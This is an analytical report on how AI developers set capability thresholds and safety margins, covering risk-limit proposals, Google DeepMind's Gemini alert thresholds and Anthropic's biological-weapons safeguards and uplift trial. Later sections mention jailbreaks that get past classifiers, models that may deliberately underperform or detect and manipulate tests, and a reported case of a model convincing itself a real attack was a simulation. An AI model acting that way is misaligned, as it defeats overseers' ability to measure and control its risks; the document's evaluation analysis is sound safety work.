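Other industries already have such limits. US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once per billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three steps for setting an AI capability threshold. A company or regulator first sets a limit on risk, for example that the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Analysts then build a risk model of how an AI system's abilities could lead to that damage. Finally, they find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the threshold, and the company tests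 for it as it does now.

The argument for this extra work is that ability is only a proxy for danger, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well their targets can defend themselves. In 2024, companies seemed mostly to ask whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe. Ignoring how likely that is can make a threshold too strict. A limit on harm would let a company hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. Setting the limit in advance would also make it harder for managers to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing a test result.

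Koessler and colleagues have doubts about their own method because it relies on estimates of AI risk, which they call "still highly unreliable". There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare. Estimating risk also requires combining what companies know about their models' capabilities with the intelligence governments hold on who might attack. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk limits inform capability thresholds but not determine them, and that companies keep basing decisions mainly on capability tests, whose results are more certain.

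This arrangement still depends on the uncertain estimate, but analysts make it at an earlier stage. If they underestimate the number of attackers tenfold, they will set the capability threshold too high, and even careful testing against it won't reveal the mistake.

Someone also has to choose the limit, and limits in other industries vary too much to provide an obvious answer. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people. It ranged from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to choose the limit for AI, because AI companies impose the risk on other people.

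### How companies choose thresholds now

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the practice of the forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Their analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model could help cause it, or start from what a model can do and ask how someone could misuse it. They consult specialists, simulate crises and study earlier technologies to arrive at a description of an ability that could enable extreme harm.

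When a model has that ability, the company has to judge whether safeguards make it safe enough to release or train further. A limit on risk would be most useful for this decision. But the Frontier Model Forum reports that risk estimates for AI are mostly qualitative, and that numerical estimates often come from experts rather than historical data.

Companies also measure added risk from different baselines. In 2025, OpenAI's biological threshold compared a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's used the online resources of 2023. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared a model with whatever else was available at the time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises this inconsistency. A moving baseline can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose ten companies in turn release models that each add 0.05 percentage points to the yearly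 probability of a catastrophe. If each model is compared with those already released, it stays under a limit of 0.06 points, but together the ten add 0.5 points.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), members had converged on a shared threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to create biological threats. But they had not agreed on what "significant" means, so each developer decides how much help is too much. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) still describes setting and evaluating thresholds for cyberattacks as challenging.

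OpenAI has partly defined a limit on harm. Its framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' policies, still gave OpenAI only 16% for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI had not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to that definition, or stated the maximum probability of such harm it would accept.

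### What experts think of the idea

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of experts run in autumn 2024 by researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statements were grouped under 13 questions, such as who should set thresholds and how to justify them.

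| Statement (shortened) | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| There are no reliable methods for estimating risk | 1.23 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds | 0.54 |
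| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The central idea of the 2024 proposal got only mild support. Respondents in the private sector gave it an average score of −0.08, while everyone else gave it 0.70. The confidence interval for that gap excluded zero, although with 98 statements to compare, a few such gaps would appear by chance. Respondents gave almost equal support to choosing the risk limit by expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59).

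The survey did not ask whether thresholds are suitable for AI, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied they are. In a public consultation around the same time, one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

### The injury-level formula with invented figures

Cost-benefit analysis of an AI safeguard can use almost the same formula as the beetles on the apple tree. Let C be the yearly cost of the safeguard, H the cost of the catastrophe, and K the share of the harm that the safeguard prevents. If the model adds Δp to the yearly probability of the catastrophe, the safeguard saves Δp × H × K a year on average. It breaks even when

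Δp = C / (H × K)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $50 million a year and prevents 80% of a $100 billion harm. Then

Δp = $50 million / ($100 billion × 0.8) = 0.000625

The safeguard is worth its cost once the model adds more than 0.0625 percentage points (one chance in 1,600) to the yearly probability of the harm. In the next table, the harm, the safeguard's effectiveness or both change by a factor of ten. These figures are also invented.

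| Harm | Share prevented | Break-even increase in yearly probability | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 80% | 0.00625 points | 1 in 16,000 |
| $100 billion | 80% | 0.0625 points | 1 in 1,600 |
| $10 billion | 80% | 0.625 points | 1 in 160 |
| $100 billion | 8% | 0.625 points | 1 in 160 |
| $10 billion | 8% | 6.25 points | 1 in 16 |

If the harm could be ten times larger or smaller, the threshold varies a hundredfold. If the safeguard might also prevent only 8% of the harm, the threshold varies a thousandfold. The rate of extra catastrophes a model must cause to justify the safeguard ranges from one every 16,000 years in the first row to one every 16 years in the last.

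A poor safeguard's high break-even point, like the weak aphid spray's, is a reason to find a better safeguard or withhold the model, not to tolerate more risk. Suppose withholding the model removes all the added risk but costs $5 billion a year in lost revenue and benefits. A company that already has the 80% safeguard should then withhold the model once it adds about 25 percentage points to the annual probability of the $100 billion harm. With the 8% safeguard, it should do so at about 5 points.

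Breaking even is a different standard from keeping harm tolerable. The break-even risk, one chance in 1,600, is about six times the level that British regulators call unacceptable for a transport accident killing 1,000 people. Many safety regulators combine the two standards. They forbid any risk above an upper limit, whatever it costs to reduce. Below that limit, they require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose a model adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk, and the limit is higher than that. The $50 million safeguard would prevent only $40 million of expected harm, but the company would probably still have to buy it.

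The pest formula also works best when the same person bears the cost of both the treatment and the damage, as a grower does. An AI company pays for its safeguards, but most victims of a catastrophe would be other people, so the company may stop adding safeguards before the break-even point unless someone makes it pay for the harm.

### Which terms are measurements and which are guesses

C is the easiest term to measure. A company knows what it spends on filters and security, though not what its users lose when a filter blocks legitimate work.

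Estimates of H are best for cybercrime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. So even a well-documented harm is uncertain by a factor of ten. For a biological attack, H is a hypothetical number of casualties. For human extinction, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that removing an immediate 10% risk would be worth at least 70% of yearly consumption, but the 10% is an assumption.

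Δp depends on how many people attempt an attack and how often they succeed. Crime reports, victim surveys and simulated networks provide evidence about cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues could not propose a working threshold for sophisticated biological attacks because nobody can observe the number of attempts, the success rate or the harm. For catastrophes in general, forecasters provide the estimates. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a cost model, uses a 75% probability of catastrophe and repeats its calculations with 25%.

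K is partly measurable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes that testers measure how long it takes to get past a model's safeguards. The developer then estimates, largely by guesswork, how many would-be attackers would give up rather than spend that time.

Anterola and colleagues combined such terms for cyberattacks. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm. They compared this with $1 billion, the damage at which California's Senate Bill 53 counts a single incident as catastrophic. To keep the added harm below that, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. But Anterola and colleagues chose the attack volumes, success rates and effects of safeguards themselves, and left out AI's help to defenders. Most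 of the $67.9 billion also comes from many small crimes, such as phishing, so it is only loosely comparable to the damage from a single incident.

Although this is one of the most detailed attempts to work back from harm, they did not use the calculation to set their threshold, which is based on ability alone. A model would cross their lowest one by completing a 32-step simulated attack on a company network at least once in a fixed number of trials, within a fixed computing budget. They chose this point because no model before 2026 had managed it, and they write that it would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

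### Why catastrophes have no yield trials

The soybean aphid team could compare harvests from plots with more and less exposure to the pest. Nobody can do this with catastrophes, because there is no second, protected world to compare with ours, and it would be unethical to let the harm happen in order to measure it.

Waiting for evidence would not work either. At the invented break-even point, the model causes one extra catastrophe every 1,600 years on average. Companies replace their models within months, but it would take about 4,800 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the added probability was below that point.

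Tests on simulated networks show whether a model can carry out an attack, and uplift trials show how much it helps people with a task. Both measure some of the steps that lead to harm but not what society would lose, so in pest terms they are closer to measuring injury than damage. Suppose a model doubles attackers' chance of success and the number of attempts stays the same, so that the yearly risk doubles. If that risk was 0.1%, the model adds 0.1 percentage points, which is above the invented threshold of 0.0625, but if it was 0.01%, the model adds only 0.01 points. An uplift trial would give the same result in both cases.

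Cybercrime is a partial exception, because it happens every day and analysts can check their estimates against later losses. But a trend fitted to many small thefts may not hold for an attack on a power grid. The aphid team, by contrast, had measurements above and below the injury level it was trying to find.

### The case for estimating anyway

The strongest reply is that a structured estimate exposes its assumptions, so other people can challenge them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they do. For one kind of attack, nine security experts estimated how these factors would change as AI systems scored higher on tests of hacking ability, then discussed their answers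 and revised them. Language models playing the part of experts produced estimates at larger scale. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published them so that experts could find precisely where they disagree, which they can't do if everyone just calls the risk "significant". In their study, estimates varied much less for the chance of success than for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. But the difference also suggests that better intelligence on criminal groups might narrow the risk estimate more than another test of the model would.

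*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes existing thresholds as fragmented and weakly connected to evidence. It recommends Bayesian networks, which link estimates so that new evidence about one, such as the success rate of phishing emails, updates the estimate of overall risk.

A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, even if it declines to estimate that risk. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a discussion between specialists in AI, nuclear power and aviation. Some doubted that numerical limits could work for a technology as new as AI, and others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. But participants also warned that numbers can hide value judgements.

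These are good reasons to publish estimates, but weaker reasons to let them set the threshold. Experts who find that they disagree about a rare catastrophe can't settle it by experiment, as entomologists could when they disagreed about spraying at 100 or 250 aphids and were able to try both and compare the yields. The link between test scores and risk also goes out of date. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, one of the two hacking tests that Murray's team had used, because the best models already solved about 93% of it.

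### Economic or nominal?

Anyone who doubts the aphid threshold can redo the calculation with a different price or growth rate. AI companies describe an ability but publish no calculation connecting it to an amount of harm. An economic threshold depends on the cost of control, but the meaning of "significantly help" would stay the same if the cost of a safeguard fell by half. Today's capability thresholds are therefore much closer to nominal thresholds than to economic ones.

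AI capability thresholds have less experience behind them than a good nominal threshold, such as the one for grasshoppers in canola. AI developers' threat models explain why an ability might be dangerous, but the developers have never seen the catastrophes they want to prevent. Adding a number would not be enough to make a threshold economic. Magic, an AI coding company, has a threshold for a model that makes finding new software flaws at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker, but the figure of ten is still a judgement unless someone connects it to harm.

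The aphid threshold of 250 did not come directly from the full calculation either, but entomologists could test it by spraying at that level and seeing whether yields suffered. Developers may eventually be able to check their cyber thresholds similarly against yearly losses, at least for common crimes. For biological weapons, they will have to keep relying on estimates of events they hope never to observe.

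## Margins below the dangerous level at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

A developer that waits until a model is dangerous to prepare safeguards will be too late, because testing and safeguards take time and models keep improving. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels to get early warning. Anthropic once required a sixfold margin but dropped it after about a year.

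### Critical levels and alerts

Google DeepMind lists version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, as the newest edition of its Frontier Safety Framework. This version sets five critical capability levels. Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches the first if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities.

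Before Google publicly releases a model that has reached a critical level, it has to write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The framework also recommends how well to protect the model's weights at each level.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes the alert thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels. The margin will last until the next regular round of tests only if abilities grow fairly smoothly from one model to the next, so Google also runs extra tests when a model is an exceptional improvement on earlier ones.

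In version 3.1, Google DeepMind describes the alerts as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. This may be just a change of wording, since the alerts have the same purpose as before. Neither description includes a number. An alert can be based on test scores, expert opinion or other evidence.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which will usually include safeguards. But if Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may adjust the alert threshold instead. Adjusting the threshold makes sense if the original was too cautious, but a company in a hurry to release a model could also do it to dismiss a real warning. Google can also test more often or change its alerts if faster progress makes the margin too small.

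Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which are easy to confuse with alerts. A model reaches a tracked level when it can contribute to harm that is "significant but not severe", whereas an alert means that it may soon be able to contribute to severe harm. Tracked levels have their own safeguards.

### The Gemini alerts

At least four Gemini models reached an alert threshold in 2025 and 2026:

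| Model | Domain | Evidence | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Cyber | Solved 4 of 12 hard skill challenges | More frequent tests, faster work on safeguards |
| 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Cyber | Solved 4 of 12 hard skill challenges | Safeguards, continued frequent tests |
| 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | CBRN | Experts estimated substantial help with parts of an attack | Release with extra safeguards |
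| 3 Pro, November 2025 | Cyber | Solved 11 of 12 hard skill challenges but none of 13 full attacks | Continued safeguards |
| 3.1 Pro, 2026 | Cyber | More capable than 3 Pro | Continued safeguards |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below the critical level for cyberattacks, according to the company's model card as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

The skill challenges test four things an attacker needs: finding information about a target, building hacking tools, using existing tools and staying hidden. A model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Google set the twelve hard challenges at the level of an experienced security professional.

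The scores are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists six hard challenges for the earlier 2.5 models, not four. Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, and for Gemini 3 Pro it allowed between 10 and 200 attempts, depending on the challenge. A model with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts, 64% in 50 and 98% in 200. Counting any success is reasonable because real attackers can also keep trying, but comparing models requires the same number of attempts.

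By November 2025 the old test was nearly too easy to show further improvement. Google had prepared a harder set of 13 challenges, in which the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none. Google took this as confirmation that the model was below the critical level, but a score of zero doesn't show how far below. Even if the 13 challenges were a random sample of such attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 20%.

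### An alert with no warning time

The CBRN alert shows how a margin can fail to give warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached that alert in May 2025. Eight internal and seven external experts examined what a poorly resourced attacker would need and estimated how much the more capable Deep Think version would help. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that they thought the model was substantially more useful than web searches for some parts of an attack. Google concluded from their judgement and the model's general capabilities that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold.

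In the same assessment, Google could not rule out that Deep Think had also reached the critical level. The alert should have come at least one round of tests earlier. Google released the model on 1 August with measures to block dangerous answers, monitoring of its use and the power to disable abusive accounts, so the lack of warning did not leave the public unprotected. Later analysis confirmed that the model had not reached the critical level.

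Gemini 3 Pro, released three months later, did not reach the CBRN alert. It was significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. But Google had revised its critical levels in September. A model reached the old CBRN level if it could significantly help a poorly resourced attacker with scientific procedures, and so increase the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. The new level requires "additional expected harm at severe scale" in particular scenarios.

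Google DeepMind (2025) said the revision sharpened the definitions to identify the most critical threats. Google's tests also suggested that Gemini 3 Pro's answers lacked the detail an attacker would need. But the definition and the model changed together, so the result can't show whether Deep Think's alert was a false alarm or Google had raised the threshold. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place anyway.

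The cyber level changed too. It had required a model to make high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper, which someone could in principle measure. The new definition again refers to additional expected harm, which is closer to what people care about but makes it harder to calculate how far a test score is from the critical level.

### Who decides at Google

For the 2.5 models, Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the evidence and made the release decisions. Cybersecurity experts judged from the test results whether a model had reached the critical level. Version 3.1 leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and does not name the council.

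*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the framework's governance section thin and criticises the limited external accountability. Outside groups test Gemini models with their own methods, but Google decides what their findings mean. Google can also count it in a model's favour if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. So Google sets the alert thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them, and can then move them.

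### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, set a numerical margin. Its tests had to give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Effective compute combines the computation used in training with improvements in method. If a new technique gets the same performance from a third of the computation, it triples the effective compute of a model trained with the same amount of computation as before.

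Anthropic also had to test whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training run. The buffer was larger than the fourfold interval, so a model that passed the warning level just after one test would still be below the dangerous level at the next.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, arguing that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise margin. The objection was fair, because to know that a warning comes at one-sixth of the dangerous level, testers have to predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do. They can check the prediction only after someone trains the larger model, and a dangerous ability may not improve at the same rate as general performance.

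The same revision lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six. A longer interval gives testers time to be more thorough, and a rushed test could miss more capability than a model gains in a few months. But a longer interval also requires a larger margin, because the model can improve more before anyone checks it again. Doubt about the right size of the buffer did not justify waiting longer between tests, though it was a good reason not to trust the figure of six for the buffer.

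### Do precursors give more warning?

Companies that can't measure how far a model is from a broad ability can still test for the smaller skills that ability depends on. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes replacing broad capability levels with a standard list of precursory capabilities, which are skills a model must have to perform the dangerous action. Companies would commit to safeguards for particular precursors. If a model had certain precursors and the company could not make a convincing safety case, the company would pause.

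Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that smaller skills are easier to define and test than phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance". With a shared list, outsiders could also compare companies and check whether each had kept its commitments.

The main objection is that researchers don't understand AI capabilities well enough to write the list, and that it would soon be out of date. An international standard usually takes about three years to develop. Pistillo replies that companies could start with the precursors they agree on, through the Frontier Model Forum, and let standards bodies refine the list later. This would avoid the wait, but the first list would probably leave out the abilities that experts understand least.

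Google's cyber tests offer some evidence that precursors give earlier warning. Gemini 3 Pro could solve nearly all the hard challenges on individual skills but could not yet complete any of the full attacks. A company testing only full attacks would have seen no sign of progress. The skill scores gave a warning but could not show how many months remained.

Precursor skills can also give little warning, because a model's chance of completing a whole attack can rise much faster than its success rate at each step. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the model must succeed at all of them in one attempt. If each step has the same independent chance of success, p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p⁵. When p rises by half, from 60% to 90%, the attack's chance of success rises more than sevenfold, from 8% to 59%.

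A model's lack of a precursor skill is reassuring only if nobody else can supply that skill. A model that can't hide its tracks may be unable to run an attack alone, but a criminal who already knows how to hide could use it for the other steps. Google DeepMind recognised that its tests of autonomous hacking could not rule out that a model would significantly help a human attacker with steps the tests did not cover.

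Precursors work better where the model itself would have to do everything. Google's researchers argue that a model trying to undermine human control would need to understand its own situation and act without raising suspicion. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of eleven challenges that tested understanding of its situation, and Gemini 3 Pro solved three. Neither was good at acting without raising suspicion. Low scores here are useful evidence against the danger, provided the models were not deliberately underperforming. Version 3.1 has a tracked level for this pair of skills, which is close to what Pistillo recommends.

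### If progress doubles

Anyone can recalculate the margin in the soybean aphid threshold, which is seven days of growth at the measured rate. The same calculation for an AI model would be

margin needed = yearly growth in effective compute ^ (delay in years)

Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which training computation and the efficiency of methods each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If the pace of progress doubled, one year would bring two years' growth, and effective compute would grow 81-fold. This is hypothetical, and in October 2026 Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research.

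The table applies these two rates to Anthropic's old sixfold buffer. The last two rows show the worst timing, when a model passes the warning level just after one test and the company doesn't find out until the next.

| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a sixfold margin runs out | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Time left after the next test, if tests are three months apart | 6.8 months | 1.9 months |
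| Time left after the next test, if tests are six months apart | 3.8 months | none |

If progress doubles in speed, the margin lasts half as long. With tests at fixed intervals, the time left to respond falls by much more than half, because the wait for the next test stays the same. If tests were six months apart, the model would pass the dangerous level about a month before the next one. If the company instead tested after every fourfold rise in effective compute, tests would come sooner as progress sped up, but the time left to respond would still halve, from about 2.2 months to 1.1.

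Doubling the rate of progress squares the margin needed for the same amount of warning. If tests are six months apart and safeguards take another three months, the company needs a margin of about 5.2 at the slower rate and 27 at the faster one.

Aphid growth varies too, and a grower with a fast-growing population has much less than a week. But entomologists have measured that variation, and the threshold and the injury level are both in aphids per plant, so a grower at the threshold can estimate how long the aphids will take to reach the injury level. Google can't make a similar estimate from a score of 11 out of 12, because it has not placed the critical level on the same scale.

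Google could measure the missing growth rate by giving each new model the same challenges with the same number of attempts, and the treatment delay by recording how long safeguards take to build. The distance to the critical level would still depend on expert judgement.

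## Uncertain tests and Anthropic's biological weapons threshold

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards while it was still unsure whether the model had reached the critical level for biological weapons. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company's threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic could not determine from tests whether Opus 4 had passed this threshold, but it applied the safeguards for a model that had passed it.

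Anthropic calls these safeguards ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, and describes them in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Slower systems check conversations afterwards. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past the safeguards. To protect the model's weights from theft, it limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. The weights are so large that a slow transfer gives security staff time to notice.

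### The burden of proof

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. OpenAI has used the same standard for cybersecurity. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the decision.

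If a company adds safeguards only after someone proves a danger, it can delay them by testing badly. Anthropic's rule removes that incentive because it requires safeguards when poor tests leave the danger uncertain. The rule also causes more false alarms. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate questions, and said it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

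The test results were only part of the reason for the decision. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, had done somewhat better than its predecessors on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to use ASL-3 on its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed a need, partly to find faults in the safeguards before they became essential.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

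Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 separates tests that can rule a danger out from tests that can rule it in. Ruling it out is easier. If an attacker would need the model for a particular skill, one clear failure to show that skill, even after testers try hard to elicit it, is strong evidence of safety. A success is much weaker evidence of danger, because someone who gets help with one step may still fail at the next. To show that a model is dangerous, testers need evidence that it helps people do much better across the whole process, which usually requires a trial with human participants.

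A model can therefore be too capable to be called safe without any proof that it would help a real attacker succeed, as was the case with Opus 4. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would have ruled out the danger, and a score above 80% would have counted as evidence of it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other, taking the best of five attempts. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

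The standard still left room for judgement. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released alongside Opus 4, scored 55% and 63.5% on the same tasks. Neither score was low enough to rule the danger out. Anthropic relied on the rest of the evidence, including Deloitte's view that Sonnet 4 was much like Sonnet 3.7, and decided that Sonnet 4 needed only the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards.

### The uplift trial

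The closest thing to a direct measurement was a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a hypothetical attacker's plan. The control group could use the internet. Other groups could also use Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
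| With Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Uplift here is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. Anthropic's threat analysis had suggested that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, and every participant made at least one critical error, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger.

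The arithmetic supports that decision. If one person in a control group of ten had scored 25% instead of 50%, the control average would have been 22.5% and Opus 4's uplift would have been exactly 2.8.

A rough range for the uplift comes from pushing both averages to the ends of their margins:

lowest = (63 − 13) / (25 + 13) = 1.3

highest = (63 + 13) / (25 − 13) = 6.3

This range is too wide, because two separate groups are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions at once. Statisticians usually handle a ratio of two averages with Fieller's method, which keeps every uplift R that fits the data within the combined margin of error. If ±13 is a 95% margin on each average, these are the values for which

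(63 − 25R)² ≤ 13² × (1 + R²)

Solving this gives an uplift between 1.6 and 5.4. But Anthropic does not define the ± where it reports the scores, and other readings give different ranges:

| If ±13 points is | 95% range for Opus 4's uplift |
|---|---|
| the standard deviation of individual scores, with eight people in each group | 1.7 to 4.2 |
| a 95% margin of error on each average | 1.6 to 5.4 |
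| the standard error of each average | about 1, with no upper limit |

The last range has no upper limit because the true control average could then be close to zero, and dividing by a number near zero gives a very large uplift.

All three ranges include 2.8. On the middle reading, if a model's true uplift were exactly 2.8, a trial like this would measure 2.53 or lower about a third of the time. Anthropic would have needed about 80 people in each group on the first reading, and about 190 on the second, for the same averages to exclude 2.8 with 95% confidence. The trial alone could not rule out an uplift of 2.8 for Sonnet 4 either, since its range on the middle reading is 1.0 to 3.6.

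The trial also could not easily have proved that Opus 4 was dangerous. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score from everyone using the model would have been only a fourfold uplift. Reaching the upper cut-off of 5 would have required a lower control score.

### Errors that a larger trial would not fix

With a hundred times as many participants, the range of 1.6 to 5.4 would shrink to about 2.4 to 2.7, which is below 2.8. But suppose the participants had used Opus 4 less skilfully than a determined attacker would, and that better use would have raised their average from 63% to 75%. The true uplift would then be 3.0, and the larger trial would have given a precise but wrong answer, because a larger sample reduces sampling error but not bias, the tendency to miss in the same direction every time.

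Several features of the trial could have made the measured uplift too low. Participants got no advice on using the tools and had only two days, while Anthropic's threat models involve repeated help over a long period. The Sonnet 4 group used an early version of the model that was probably less capable than the released version.

Elicitation can fall short in other ways. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to test models without their safety training, so that refusals would not hide the models' capabilities, and to consider the tools and fine-tuning available to a realistic attacker. But on one of the virology tasks, the final versions with safety training scored higher than the versions without it. Anthropic therefore gave decision-makers the best score that any version had achieved on each test.

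Other features of the trial could have made the measured uplift too high. Writing a plan doesn't require materials, persistence or laboratory skill, and Anthropic calls such trials substantially weaker proxies for the real world. Most of the experts it surveyed thought that tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing, was an important barrier, but some thought its importance was overstated. Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the second view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, and warn that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge, or on inadequate benchmarks, may create a false sense of security. Having more people write plans could not settle this disagreement, but studies of laboratory skill might. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had funded some of these studies.

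A test can also become too easy. Experts averaged 22.1% on a set of virology questions with images, and Anthropic used that score as the test's threshold. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts, yet Anthropic had judged it to be below the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic could therefore no longer use a pass on the test to identify which models needed stronger safeguards, and adding more questions of the same difficulty would not have changed that.

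When tests saturate like this, companies fall back on softer evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how this happened in Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of AI research skills. Most of the relevant tests had saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, a small sample of people judging their own employer's model.

Models that recognise a test are harder to correct for, because they may then behave differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions. It lists as one limitation of this assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

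A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes an account of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, recognising that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real. The model then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". The case involved hacking rather than biology, and the model mistook a real setting for a test instead of the reverse, but it is evidence that what a model believes about being tested can change what it does. If a model holds back whenever it recognises a biology test, its scores will stay low however many times the test is repeated.

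### A narrower threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which are harder to make than known ones. In May 2025 this threshold was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, and the company was confident that Opus 4 was well below it.

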